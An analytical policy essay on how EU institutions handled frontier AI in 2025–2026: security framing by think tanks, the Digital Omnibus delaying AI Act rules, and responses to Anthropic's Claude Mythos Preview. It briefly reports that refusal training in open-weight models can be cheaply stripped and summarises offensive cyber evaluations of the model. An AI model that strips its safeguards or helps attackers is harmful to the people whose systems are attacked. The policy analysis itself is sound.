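The Future of Life Institute (2026) responded formally to the Commission's detailed draft rules on evaluating models and conducting enforcement proceedings, and made seven recommendations. It welcomed the draft mainly because the rules offered legal certainty and helped the EU to scrutinise models and hold their providers accountable. It hardly used the word "security" in making those points.

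The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, concentrated on emergencies. It published an explainer on how an international framework for AI crisis preparedness could stop hazards from escalating, and asked 44 civil society organisations which of ten governance mechanisms should take priority. In April 2026, it counted 96 Commission initiatives to strengthen European AI sovereignty and asked for more transparent budgets.

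The starkest wording came from supporters of ControlAI, a British campaign that is also active in Germany. Fortune (2026) quoted one who wanted superintelligent AI "formally recognized as a national and global security threat". In the same sentence she asked for significant investment in Britain's own AI, which a government could easily grant while ignoring the rest of her request.

### Why they spoke of security

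These groups may have chosen the word "security" because they believed it was accurate or because they thought it would be persuasive. The Centre for Future Generations was already concerned about frontier models before the EU's new strategies. In its recommendations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it reminded governments that they had promised in Seoul in 2024 to help set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models and identify thresholds for them.

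Advocates did adapt their wording to their audience, though. The Commission asked for evidence on long-term resilience in February 2025, and the Centre for Future Generations answered in those terms. In a later submission to the Commission, the Centre proposed to "reframe" Europe as a "governance enabler" instead of a source of constraints. Advocates writing for people already worried about AI saw no need for such reframing. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post urging readers to answer an AI Office consultation, presented technical questions about computing thresholds as important for "AI safety".

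These groups most likely believed in the danger and emphasised the parts of it that each reader was responsible for, as advocates ordinarily do. The documents are therefore better evidence of which arguments the groups expected to work than of which ones did.

### Attackers and defenders want the same models

The Centre for Future Generations illustrated the danger with an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, against major targets around the world and broke into several. The centre conceded that the techniques were familiar but argued that the scale at which AI agents could run complex campaigns had changed. Real attacks are better evidence than test scores, though this evidence comes from the company that made the model. The evidence on biological weapons is more disputed.

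The strongest objection, which is compatible with all of this, is that defenders need the same models. The centre itself says defenders are already behind because, unlike attackers, they have to follow procurement rules and data protection law and go through long implementation cycles. A rule that delays a model's release in Europe could widen the gap. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that European institutions cannot help companies close security holes if they don't know which ones frontier models are finding.

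Advocates replied that authorities could control who gets a model first, for example through a licensing system in which a public authority approves the users. Świeboda considered licensing but rejected it because he thought it would resemble the way intelligence agencies keep secret stocks of software flaws, and would leave many civilian infrastructure operators without the defensive tools. Anthropic's scheme gave early access to more than 40 organisations. Świeboda preferred a broader version, as he worried that the original could give a few companies a competitive advantage.

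This reply is convincing as far as it goes, and structured access is probably the best answer available. But once the debate is about who gets a model first, what governments want changes, because a ministry can address its own worries by getting early access and no longer needs the AI Office to oversee anyone.

### Why the EU and not each country

The least controversial part of the argument is that the harm crosses borders. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Europe's infrastructure is so interconnected that the EU is only as secure as its weakest part, and asked larger member states to share defensive models with smaller ones. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggested preparing for cross-border AI crises. For example, a UN office could draft protocols for incidents, and the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

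None of this clearly requires an EU regulator for AI models. National cybersecurity agencies could share information and defensive tools with each other, and Chatham House's proposals rely on global bodies.

The better reply, which concerns the release of a model more than the attack, is that companies usually offer a model across the single market at once, so a check by one government would either have little effect or split the market. The centre made a similar commercial argument, that companies sign the Code partly because one EU-wide standard is easier than 27 national ones. The point about release is a good reason for EU action, but it would apply equally if the models were merely unreliable, so it does not by itself show that they are a security matter.

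### Checks before release, and models that anyone can download

The case for checking models early rests on a gap in the Code, which requires companies to give the AI Office a full report only at release. Torchio and Goodgeri called this dangerous because regulators might learn about a new capability too late to act.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can take a faulty chatbot offline, but it cannot recall a model that has been downloaded to thousands of computers. The Centre for Future Generations pointed out that anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

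Open-weight models are also the biggest problem for the argument, because many come from developers over whom the EU has little influence. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while the American frontier models are closed, according to the Centre for Future Generations in its work on open digital systems. The EU could examine every American model and still face an equally dangerous Chinese one some months later. Świeboda cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that open-source and Chinese developers might match Mythos within six to twelve months. The Commission acknowledged in its July 2026 action plan that open models were narrowing the gap and that criminals would increasingly have access to frontier capabilities.

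Advocates can answer that a delay is still useful. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, described an optimistic scenario in which companies routinely share dangerous capabilities with defenders before attackers get them. In a more neutral scenario, open-source developers adopt responsible release practices to protect their reputation and market access, and the EU uses its trade leverage to shape those practices. But CEPS also cited a finding by the consultancy PwC that the time between a model's release and its use as a weapon shrank dramatically during 2025, and a head start helps defenders less as that time shrinks.

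How much a delay helps also depends on the threat. In six months, a software company can find and fix many flaws, provided its customers install the updates. There is no equivalent fix for a new pathogen, and vaccines, stockpiles and detection systems take much longer to put in place than a patch. A check before release might therefore matter more for biology, because there is less to fall back on, but the resulting delay would achieve less unless governments used the time well.

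Open models pose a problem for advocates of treating frontier AI as a security matter. The Centre for Future Generations considers them key to digital sovereignty because Europeans can run and modify them under EU law. It therefore wanted to fund research into safeguards that survive tampering, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or making a model unlearn it. The centre admitted that this might be technically impossible. In that case, it wrote, Europe would have to choose between dangerous models and restrictions that make it more dependent on foreign ones. Advocates who put sovereignty ahead of security might reject the restrictions.

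### Doubts about the AI Office

The AI Office's one decisive advantage is that it already has legal powers over the companies that make frontier models. Its advocates were less sure about its abilities. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that the Office's mandate, independence and budget were limited.

Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, argued instead that AI security institutes on the British model are best placed to secure reliable access to frontier models for European governments. CEPA wanted a secure European testing facility, and a classified or restricted route within the AI Act for models with strategic cyber capabilities. It expected the EU to delay or simplify its rules instead, which would not create a testing facility.

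Defenders of the AI Office can reply that staff shortages are fixable and that few countries have anything better. The Centre for Future Generations found that European policymakers often rely on outside sources for technical claims about frontier AI because Europe has no leading frontier developers. It described capacity on the continent as still emerging and noted that Germany did not take part in key international forums on AI safety. A testing institute would have no power to fine a company or order a recall unless lawmakers granted it. An institute could run the tests and the AI Office could act on the results.

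Security ministries pose a more political problem, because an interior minister who accepts that frontier models endanger the state might invoke the national-security exclusion to keep the AI Office from handling the issue.

This objection is legally weak because models sold to the public stay under the Act. According to the article on Verfassungsblog, the exclusion also contradicts earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it. But the ministry can achieve its aim without a court ruling by having its own services test models, signing its own agreements with developers and declining to share what it learns.

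### Whether a threat leads to regulation

The advocates were attempting what international relations scholars call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed the concept in the 1990s. Securitisation only succeeds if the audience accepts the claim. Tech Policy Press gives an example from France, where parliament's intelligence committee described foreign interference as an "omnipresent and lasting threat". A 2024 law authorised an experimental algorithm to look for suspicious activity linked to such interference.

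The advocates of AI oversight tried a milder version. They described a grave threat but asked for ordinary measures, mostly under an existing law. These demands were easier to defend because nobody had to suspend normal rules. However, a minister who takes the threat seriously may find a few dozen more officials in Brussels an odd response, and may prefer something bigger, such as a sovereign AI model or a cyber defence programme.

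In its January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, the Commission acknowledged that AI was reshaping both the tools of defence and the tactics of adversaries, but it did not conclude that anyone should examine the models more closely. The European Policy Centre found that the proposal did not give priority to the risks of frontier models. According to Świeboda, it concentrated on certification, overly complex rules and supply chain security.

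The centre's own ratings don't settle the matter either. Its staff gave the top tractability score to cyber defence, which costs companies little, and to promoting the Code, which mostly means persuading other countries. The argument would ultimately have to make a reluctant economy ministry accept stricter duties for developers, and the staff did not score a proposal to do that.

### Loss of control, fundamental rights and secrecy

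Security ministries are used to looking for an adversary, so the argument tends to emphasise misuse over loss of control. Loss of control fits poorly into a strategy about criminals and hostile states. The Centre for Future Generations put research on controlling AI systems under "Lead" rather than "Defend", even though it considered the work very urgent.

This weakness is avoidable. Britain's renamed institute kept working on loss of control, and the EU's own preparedness strategy is meant to cover hazards whatever their origin, so the subject fits better under civil protection than under defence. The Future Society's work on AI crises goes in this direction, since a hazard can escalate without anyone intending it.

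Fundamental rights are harder to accommodate. Torchio and Goodgeri describe how the second draft of the Code separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and even public security. Critics objected that this made assessing large-scale discrimination optional. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the final text's removal of the two lists. However, companies must still assess the same four risks every time, and Torchio and Goodgeri wanted the AI Office to add discrimination to them.

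Groups that defend the AI Act on grounds of rights therefore had little reason to adopt the security argument. On 15 April 2026, the day of the Pour Demain letter, the digital-rights network EDRi issued an *Open Letter* (2026) signed by 41 organisations and experts. The signatories asked the EU institutions to reject the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act, citing fundamental rights and consumer protection. Advocates of frontier oversight wanted a stronger AI Office, and the most prominent of their think tanks had seen some promise in the Omnibus. The two camps were defending different parts of the same law, so a government could more easily satisfy one and ignore the other.

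The worry about secrecy is that officials will use the word "security" to avoid scrutiny. The French cases that Tech Policy Press describes show how experimental powers can spread while the safeguards remain unclear. But those cases concern states using AI to watch people, so they do not show that testing a company's model for hacking skills leads to surveillance. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Świeboda wanted new norms for disclosing software flaws that would withhold such details.

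A sensible compromise would be to classify the dangerous test results but publish the fact that a test took place, the rules for it and the AI Office's decision. Outsiders would also need to be able to question those decisions. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum, which ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) describes as the only formal mechanism for including civil society in the law's implementation. At the end of April 2026, seven months after a call for expressions of interest, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking the AI Office when the forum would start.

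## Mid-2025 to spring 2026: competitiveness and the simplification of the AI Act

While think tanks were making a security case for overseeing frontier models, the ministries responsible for the AI Act were discussing how to delay it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI by a year or more and left the duties for the most capable models unchanged. This is weak evidence that the security argument succeeded, because the reasons governments gave for the delay didn't apply to those duties. When governments mentioned security, they mostly wanted to keep the AI Office from overseeing their police.

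### Draghi's report and the industry letters

The case against the AI Act drew on a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Draghi attributed most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its weakness in technology, which he blamed partly on regulation. He counted around 100 EU technology laws and gave the AI Act as an example of an overcautious one, citing its extra duties for general-purpose models above a computing threshold. The security argument depends on those same duties. Security was also one of Draghi's main themes, but he meant Europe's arms industry and its dependence on foreign suppliers.

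On 20 March 2025, the day after the defence White Paper, heads of government set targets for simplification, asking for cuts of at least 25% in the cost of administrative burdens, and 35% for small and medium-sized companies. This could save EUR 37.5 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note by the Polish government, then chairing the Council.

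Companies complained mostly about timing. The duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025, and the Code of Practice was late. Weeks before that date, CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, asked for a pause and warned that the EU would otherwise "risk stalling innovation altogether", according to KFGO. It also argued that the EU needed to act to secure the EUR 3.4 trillion it hoped to gain from AI (Stieffatre, *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce also supported a delay, citing European competitiveness.

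European founders and investors followed on 1 July with a letter that pointed to the delayed Code, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, had begun drafting it shortly after his prime minister called for a pause. The letter called the existing timetable a "rushed ticking time bomb", as quoted by BeBeez. More than 45 companies then asked for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act*.

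These letters threatened the rules for AI models, but the Commission published the Code that same month and let the duties apply on time, which removed the main complaint.

### Which governments asked for a pause

The idea reached digital ministers at their meeting of 6 June 2025. In its note for the meeting, Poland listed a "stop the clock" mechanism among the ideas it had collected from stakeholders. Under this mechanism, the EU would postpone a law if compliance tools such as technical standards were not ready. The note's examples were the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Dariusz Standerski, the Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, promoted the mechanism in person, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. But PYMNTS quotes him saying that to postpone enforcement for a year and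 do nothing in the meantime "would be in vain". The motto of Poland's presidency was "Security, Europe!", but its digital ministry treated the AI Act as a matter of red tape.

Czechia went furthest. According to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, its deputy minister of industry and trade, Jan Kavalírek, wanted a two-year postponement of every part of the Act not yet in place. Read literally, that included the duties for general-purpose models, which were two months away. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, disagreed, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

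Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing the deadlines because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, did not rule out postponing parts of the Act for the same reason.

Sweden then took the request to the heads of government. In February, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had warned that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" (Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025)). In June he told the Swedish parliament that the Act was an example of "confusing EU regulations" because it was coming into force without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause* (2025) reports that he was the first head of government to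 call for a pause.

The requests became narrower after the duties on models took effect in August. Poland later proposed delaying penalties for high-risk systems, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, also cited the lack of standards for high-risk systems in pushing for a pause. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

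Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that Germany sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests in October, after weeks of negotiation within the government. Germany wanted to delay the high-risk rules by a year, delete the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights and widen the exemption for research. It also asked the Commission to revise the criteria for the systemic-risk class and to look beyond computing power.

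That last request would have changed the model rules, but it is hard to say whether it would have weakened them. The Code had also asked the Commission to look into other measures. Defining the class by what models can do, rather than by the size of the training run, would fit concerns about weapons better, but it could also exempt a European developer of a large model from the extra duties.

France joined the call at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November. Its minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, said that the Act came with too many uncertainties and that "we simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate" (Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). France and Germany asked for some duties on high-risk systems to be postponed by 12 months. Their joint roadmap named frontier AI as one of seven priorities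 for making Europe less dependent, according to CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit*.

By the end of 2025, Sweden and Czechia had made requests broad enough to stop the model duties, Germany wanted to change which models those duties covered, and Poland and France were concentrating on high-risk systems. A prime minister and officials in charge of digital policy or industry spoke for these governments.

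### What the Omnibus delayed

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus the next day, 19 November. It consisted of two bills, one on data protection and cybersecurity reporting and one on AI.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by a fixed date at the latest. The Council kept only the fixed dates. Denmark and Ireland welcomed this in their comments on the draft, and the German industry federation BDI had lobbied for a fixed date because it wanted certainty for planning.

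Ambassadors adopted the Council's position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March. The final talks overran because the two sides disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

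| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
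| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay was sound. The Commission published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, only in autumn 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, and no company could have relied on that presumption in August.

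### What changed for general-purpose models

According to the compliance site Your AI Reference, the Omnibus did not amend the core duties of model providers or the computing threshold. But it changed who supervises the products that these companies build on their own models.

Under the AI Act, a chatbot is a system, and so is a recruitment tool that runs on the same model. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group makes both the model and the system. If a start-up builds the recruitment tool on another company's model, the national authorities supervise the tool.

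The Council's draft also gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections, with help from the national police if a company obstructed them. Providers would have to report serious incidents involving the high-risk systems in the Office's remit directly to the Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* confirms that the final law expanded the Office's enforcement powers.

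The AI Office can now examine a frontier model together with the developer's product. This allows closer oversight, because a developer's safeguards, such as a filter on what users may ask, are often part of the product. The Office gained these powers as a simplification measure, since companies prefer dealing with one authority to dealing with 27. In this instance, the competitiveness argument did more to expand the Office's powers than the security argument had.

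### Why the model duties survived

The simplest explanation is that the duties on model providers already applied. In the preamble to their draft, governments justified the new dates by the late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Model providers needed none of these because they had the Code and were supervised by the AI Office. Their duties had also been in force for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Governments would have had to suspend a working system after most of the relevant companies had signed up to it. The timing supports this explanation, since the broad requests from Sweden and Czechia date from before August 2025 and later requests concentrate on high-risk systems.

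It probably helped that the systemic-risk duties affect few European companies. The systemic-risk class was meant for a small group of providers, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state. BDI asked for relief from the high-risk rules, which cost its members money. This explanation is inferred from who would have gained, and the ministers quoted above did not give it as a reason. France also had a motive to argue against the systemic-risk duties, because Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is French.

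There is much less evidence that security was the reason. Public arguments for the AI Act were about rights. Civil society groups called the proposed delay a threat to democracy (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, *Attempts to delay the AI Act are a threat to democracy*). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarised the concerns about the wider Omnibus as how to simplify while ensuring fundamental rights. Parliament's civil liberties committee, which also deals with policing, was one of two committees in charge of the AI bill, so members who wanted to raise security had a natural place to do so.

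The new ban on sexual images made without consent is a useful comparison. Spain proposed it to the Council during a negotiation meant to reduce regulation. Ireland supported it, Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus, and Finland opposed any addition that might cause delay, but the ban still became law. Governments were therefore willing to add a rule about dangerous AI when they cared enough about the harm. Advocates of frontier oversight could reply that they had less need for a new rule because Article 55 already covered their concerns.

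### How governments used security in the negotiations

The Omnibus went through the Antici Group, the diplomats who prepare ambassadors' meetings. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the comments 21 governments made on a draft in February 2026. The filing codes on its cover include those for cyber issues and civil protection, so security officials could follow the Omnibus.

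Poland came closest to making the security argument. It wrote that the AI Office would need the staff and technology to respond to incidents in general-purpose systems as effectively as specialised agencies do, and that cyber defence should take into account that both attackers and response teams use AI. It proposed a new paragraph obliging the AI Office to coordinate with national and EU cybersecurity authorities when it supervises AI systems and general-purpose models. This would have involved cyber agencies in the oversight of frontier models without adding to developers' duties.

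Other governments used arguments about security, or something close to it, to limit the AI Office. Austria argued that a supervisor gains deep insight into the internal processes and data of the organisations it examines, so oversight of AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts had to stay with an independent national authority. In its view, the AI Office did not qualify because it "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". Austria also pointed out that police forces might develop general-purpose models for their own use, and that the AI Office would then supervise them.

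The Netherlands objected to letting AI Office inspectors into its police or court premises. It also saw a practical problem with giving the AI Office exclusive powers, because national authorities could not step in if the office decided not to pursue a case.

Germany took a middle position. It thought it important that the AI Office oversee the systems of companies whose models pose systemic risk, but was sceptical about centralising more than that. The government told the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, that it had pressed for effective exceptions for security authorities.

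These objections worked. The Council's mandate of 13 March left national authorities in charge of AI in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Parliament also limited the AI Office's exclusive powers (Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*). The exceptions cover the tools police use, not the models criminals might use, so they do not weaken Article 55. But they suggest that interior ministries still saw the AI Act mainly as a law regulating the tools they use themselves.

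The AI Act would have faced this pressure even as a security law, so advocates had little reason to expect the word "security" to protect a rule from the competitiveness argument. The Cyber Resilience Act is a security law, and Poland's note still included it among the laws the EU might postpone. France and Germany had announced in August 2025 that they would jointly propose simpler rules on "AI, cyber and data policy", according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Some of this simplification is harmless. A company hit by a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities under different laws, and a single report would save work without hiding anything.

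### The Cybersecurity Act revision

The Commission had another chance to deal with frontier models on 20 January 2026, when it proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act, the law governing ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Policy Centre thought the proposal gave frontier AI too little priority, because the existing arrangements for software flaws assume that people deal with flaws slowly, one at a time, and a model that finds many quickly would overwhelm those arrangements.

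The official texts support the criticism. The full title of the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) lists ENISA, cybersecurity certification and the security of technology supply chains. The summary on the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* page puts ransomware at the core of the threat and mentions AI in the same sentence as quantum computing. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, ENISA would gain new tasks, such as issuing early alerts about cyber threats and helping respond to ransomware.

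The Commission has a reasonable defence. The Cybersecurity Act covers an agency, certificates and suppliers, and the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test for offensive cyber capabilities. Repeating that duty in another law would have created the kind of overlap the Omnibus was meant to remove.

But this doesn't answer the point about speed. ENISA could only warn companies about flaws that a new model had found if somebody told it about them, and developers send their test results to the AI Office. A formal link between the two would have cost companies nothing, and Poland asked for something close to it a month later in its comments on the Omnibus.

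The Commission drafted the proposal before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI opens with the statement that frontier AI "is marking a shift in cybersecurity".

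## April to September 2026: Claude Mythos and the ministries that asked for access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. Four weeks later the eurozone's finance ministers discussed the model with their bank supervisors in Brussels. Finance ministries had played little part in the AI Act. They mainly wanted European banks and companies to be able to use Mythos, and did not approach it as regulators.

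### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at finding software flaws to its general ability to write code and reason. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

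Attackers could use the same skill. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. It therefore gave the model only to defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to USD 100 million of free use.

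Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous output. In June, it conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to do so.

This was structured access, and advocates of the security argument had reason to approve of the caution. But a private company was deciding whose software to protect first, and all eleven launch partners were American. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos, while its European competitors could not. Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's capabilities with US officials. The AI Office had less information. Świeboda noted that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the office did not get full early access.

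The law was little help to the Commission at this stage, partly because the Commission's enforcement powers were still months away. The Code's full report is also due only when a model reaches the EU market, and it was arguable whether a model that only a few dozen chosen organisations could use had done so. The cautious release may therefore have left the Commission knowing less about the model than an ordinary release would have.

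### What the British tests measured

The most useful independent evidence came from outside the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its results within days of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of separate hacking puzzles. At expert level, where no model had solved any puzzles before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

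The second test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take full control. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

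In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version had failed every time. Anthropic had not announced a new product between the two tests. The AI Security Institute concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what frontier AI can do. A regulator who tests a model only on the day of its release could miss a change of this size.

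These figures come from simulated networks that had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and the model started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute also estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. But only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the set was too easy to show its limit.

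OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. That is a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's more dramatic language, although a few uneventful weeks are weak evidence of what attackers will do once such models are common. Świeboda had also suspected that Mythos Preview's performance might not fully match Anthropic's claims.

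European governments could not settle the question themselves. Shortly before the finance ministers met, EU officials told the Spanish news agency EFE that nobody in the EU had access to Mythos and that every assessment relied on rumours and other people's analysis (*El Eurogrupo analizará el impacto en la banca de Mythos*). The officials expected the ministers to have too little information to decide anything in their first discussion.

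### The finance ministers' debate of 4 May

The Eurogroup is the informal meeting of finance ministers from countries that use the euro. Twice a year it discusses banks with Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, and Dominique Laboureix, who heads the EU body that winds up failing banks. Mythos went onto the agenda of one of these discussions. The ministers had already encountered the subject at that spring's International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in Washington, where it had alarmed financial officials.

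On 4 May the Eurogroup agreed to hold a series of talks on the risks that frontier models pose to the eurozone's economic security, especially its banks. Its president, Greece's finance minister Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said the banking sector was sound but there was no room for complacency, according to EFE's *El Eurogrupo vigilará el impacto de nuevos modelos de IA*. He warned that the models might soon pose "challenges of a potentially systemic nature" and wanted a framework that "supports both stability and competitiveness". Unlike critics of the AI Act, who usually treated these goals as conflicting, he presented them as compatible.

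Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, made the most specific demands. He wanted early access to such models for the whole EU, and said that Europe could not be a second-class region that had to wait for the means to defend itself. He and other ministers feared both that criminals would attack European companies and that these companies would fall behind American ones, according to GMT8 Press' *Finance ministers across Europe hope to obtain access to Mythos* (2026).

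Behind closed doors, Cuerpo also suggested using laws such as the AI Act to help secure access, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*. This was the most interesting proposal of the day because an economy minister was treating the AI Act as a source of leverage for Europe. It was only a small shift for Spain, whose digital minister had already resisted calls in 2025 to pause the Act's implementation.

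The proposal would also have been hard to carry out, because the Commission's power to demand access for an evaluation does not give banks the right to use the model. At most, the Commission could use its powers to bargain with Anthropic, which sells other models in Europe and has an interest in good relations with the office that supervises them.

Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, was more cautious. He told reporters that Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, and that the Commission was assessing the implications "in light of the EU policies and legislation" (Reuters, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, 2026). The talks also covered whether European companies, particularly banks, could use the model to test their own resilience, according to Denuit's *European Commission is in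 contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Dombrovskis said that Anthropic tightly controlled the model because of "concerns about potential misuse", and he did not object to the restrictions.

Pierrakakis spoke more about the United States than about Anthropic. He said that Europe needed to open channels to Washington, and that part of the problem was whether it was strong enough to take part in talks as an equal. His remark about strength pointed towards spending on European technology, as did the Eurogroup's next two meetings.

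### The bank supervisors turn to the banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks but has no authority over AI developers, so it addressed the danger through the banks. In early June, Frank Elderson of its executive board warned that technological disruption and geopolitical fragmentation were putting pressure on financial infrastructure. He linked this pressure to Europe's reliance on external providers of technology, energy and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*.

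On 7 July Buch wrote to the chief executives of all 110 banks the ECB directly supervises. She described the latest models as a "long-term shift" in the threat, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each bank had until 31 October to submit an action plan. Besides short-term steps, supervisors wanted structural changes, such as replacing outdated technology that suppliers no longer maintain, preparing to recover from a successful attack and sharing information (ECB, 2026). Banks also had to find out how much they relied on other companies' software and whether those suppliers were prepared, according to *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters.

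On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors dangers to the whole financial system, issued its own warning about frontier models. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) describes the ECB's letter as a marked escalation in what supervisors expect. The board uses "systemic risk" to mean an attack that spreads from one bank to others, which differs from the term's meaning in the AI Act.

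The letter had the most immediate practical effect of any official reaction to Mythos, because it set a deadline and the supervisors can follow up bank by bank. They were already assessing the plans when they reported to the Eurogroup for its meeting of 9 November. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), they wrote that frontier models made it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit flaws. They also welcomed the Commission's plans to make banks more competitive, partly by streamlining regulation, so they too saw simpler rules as compatible with taking frontier AI seriously.

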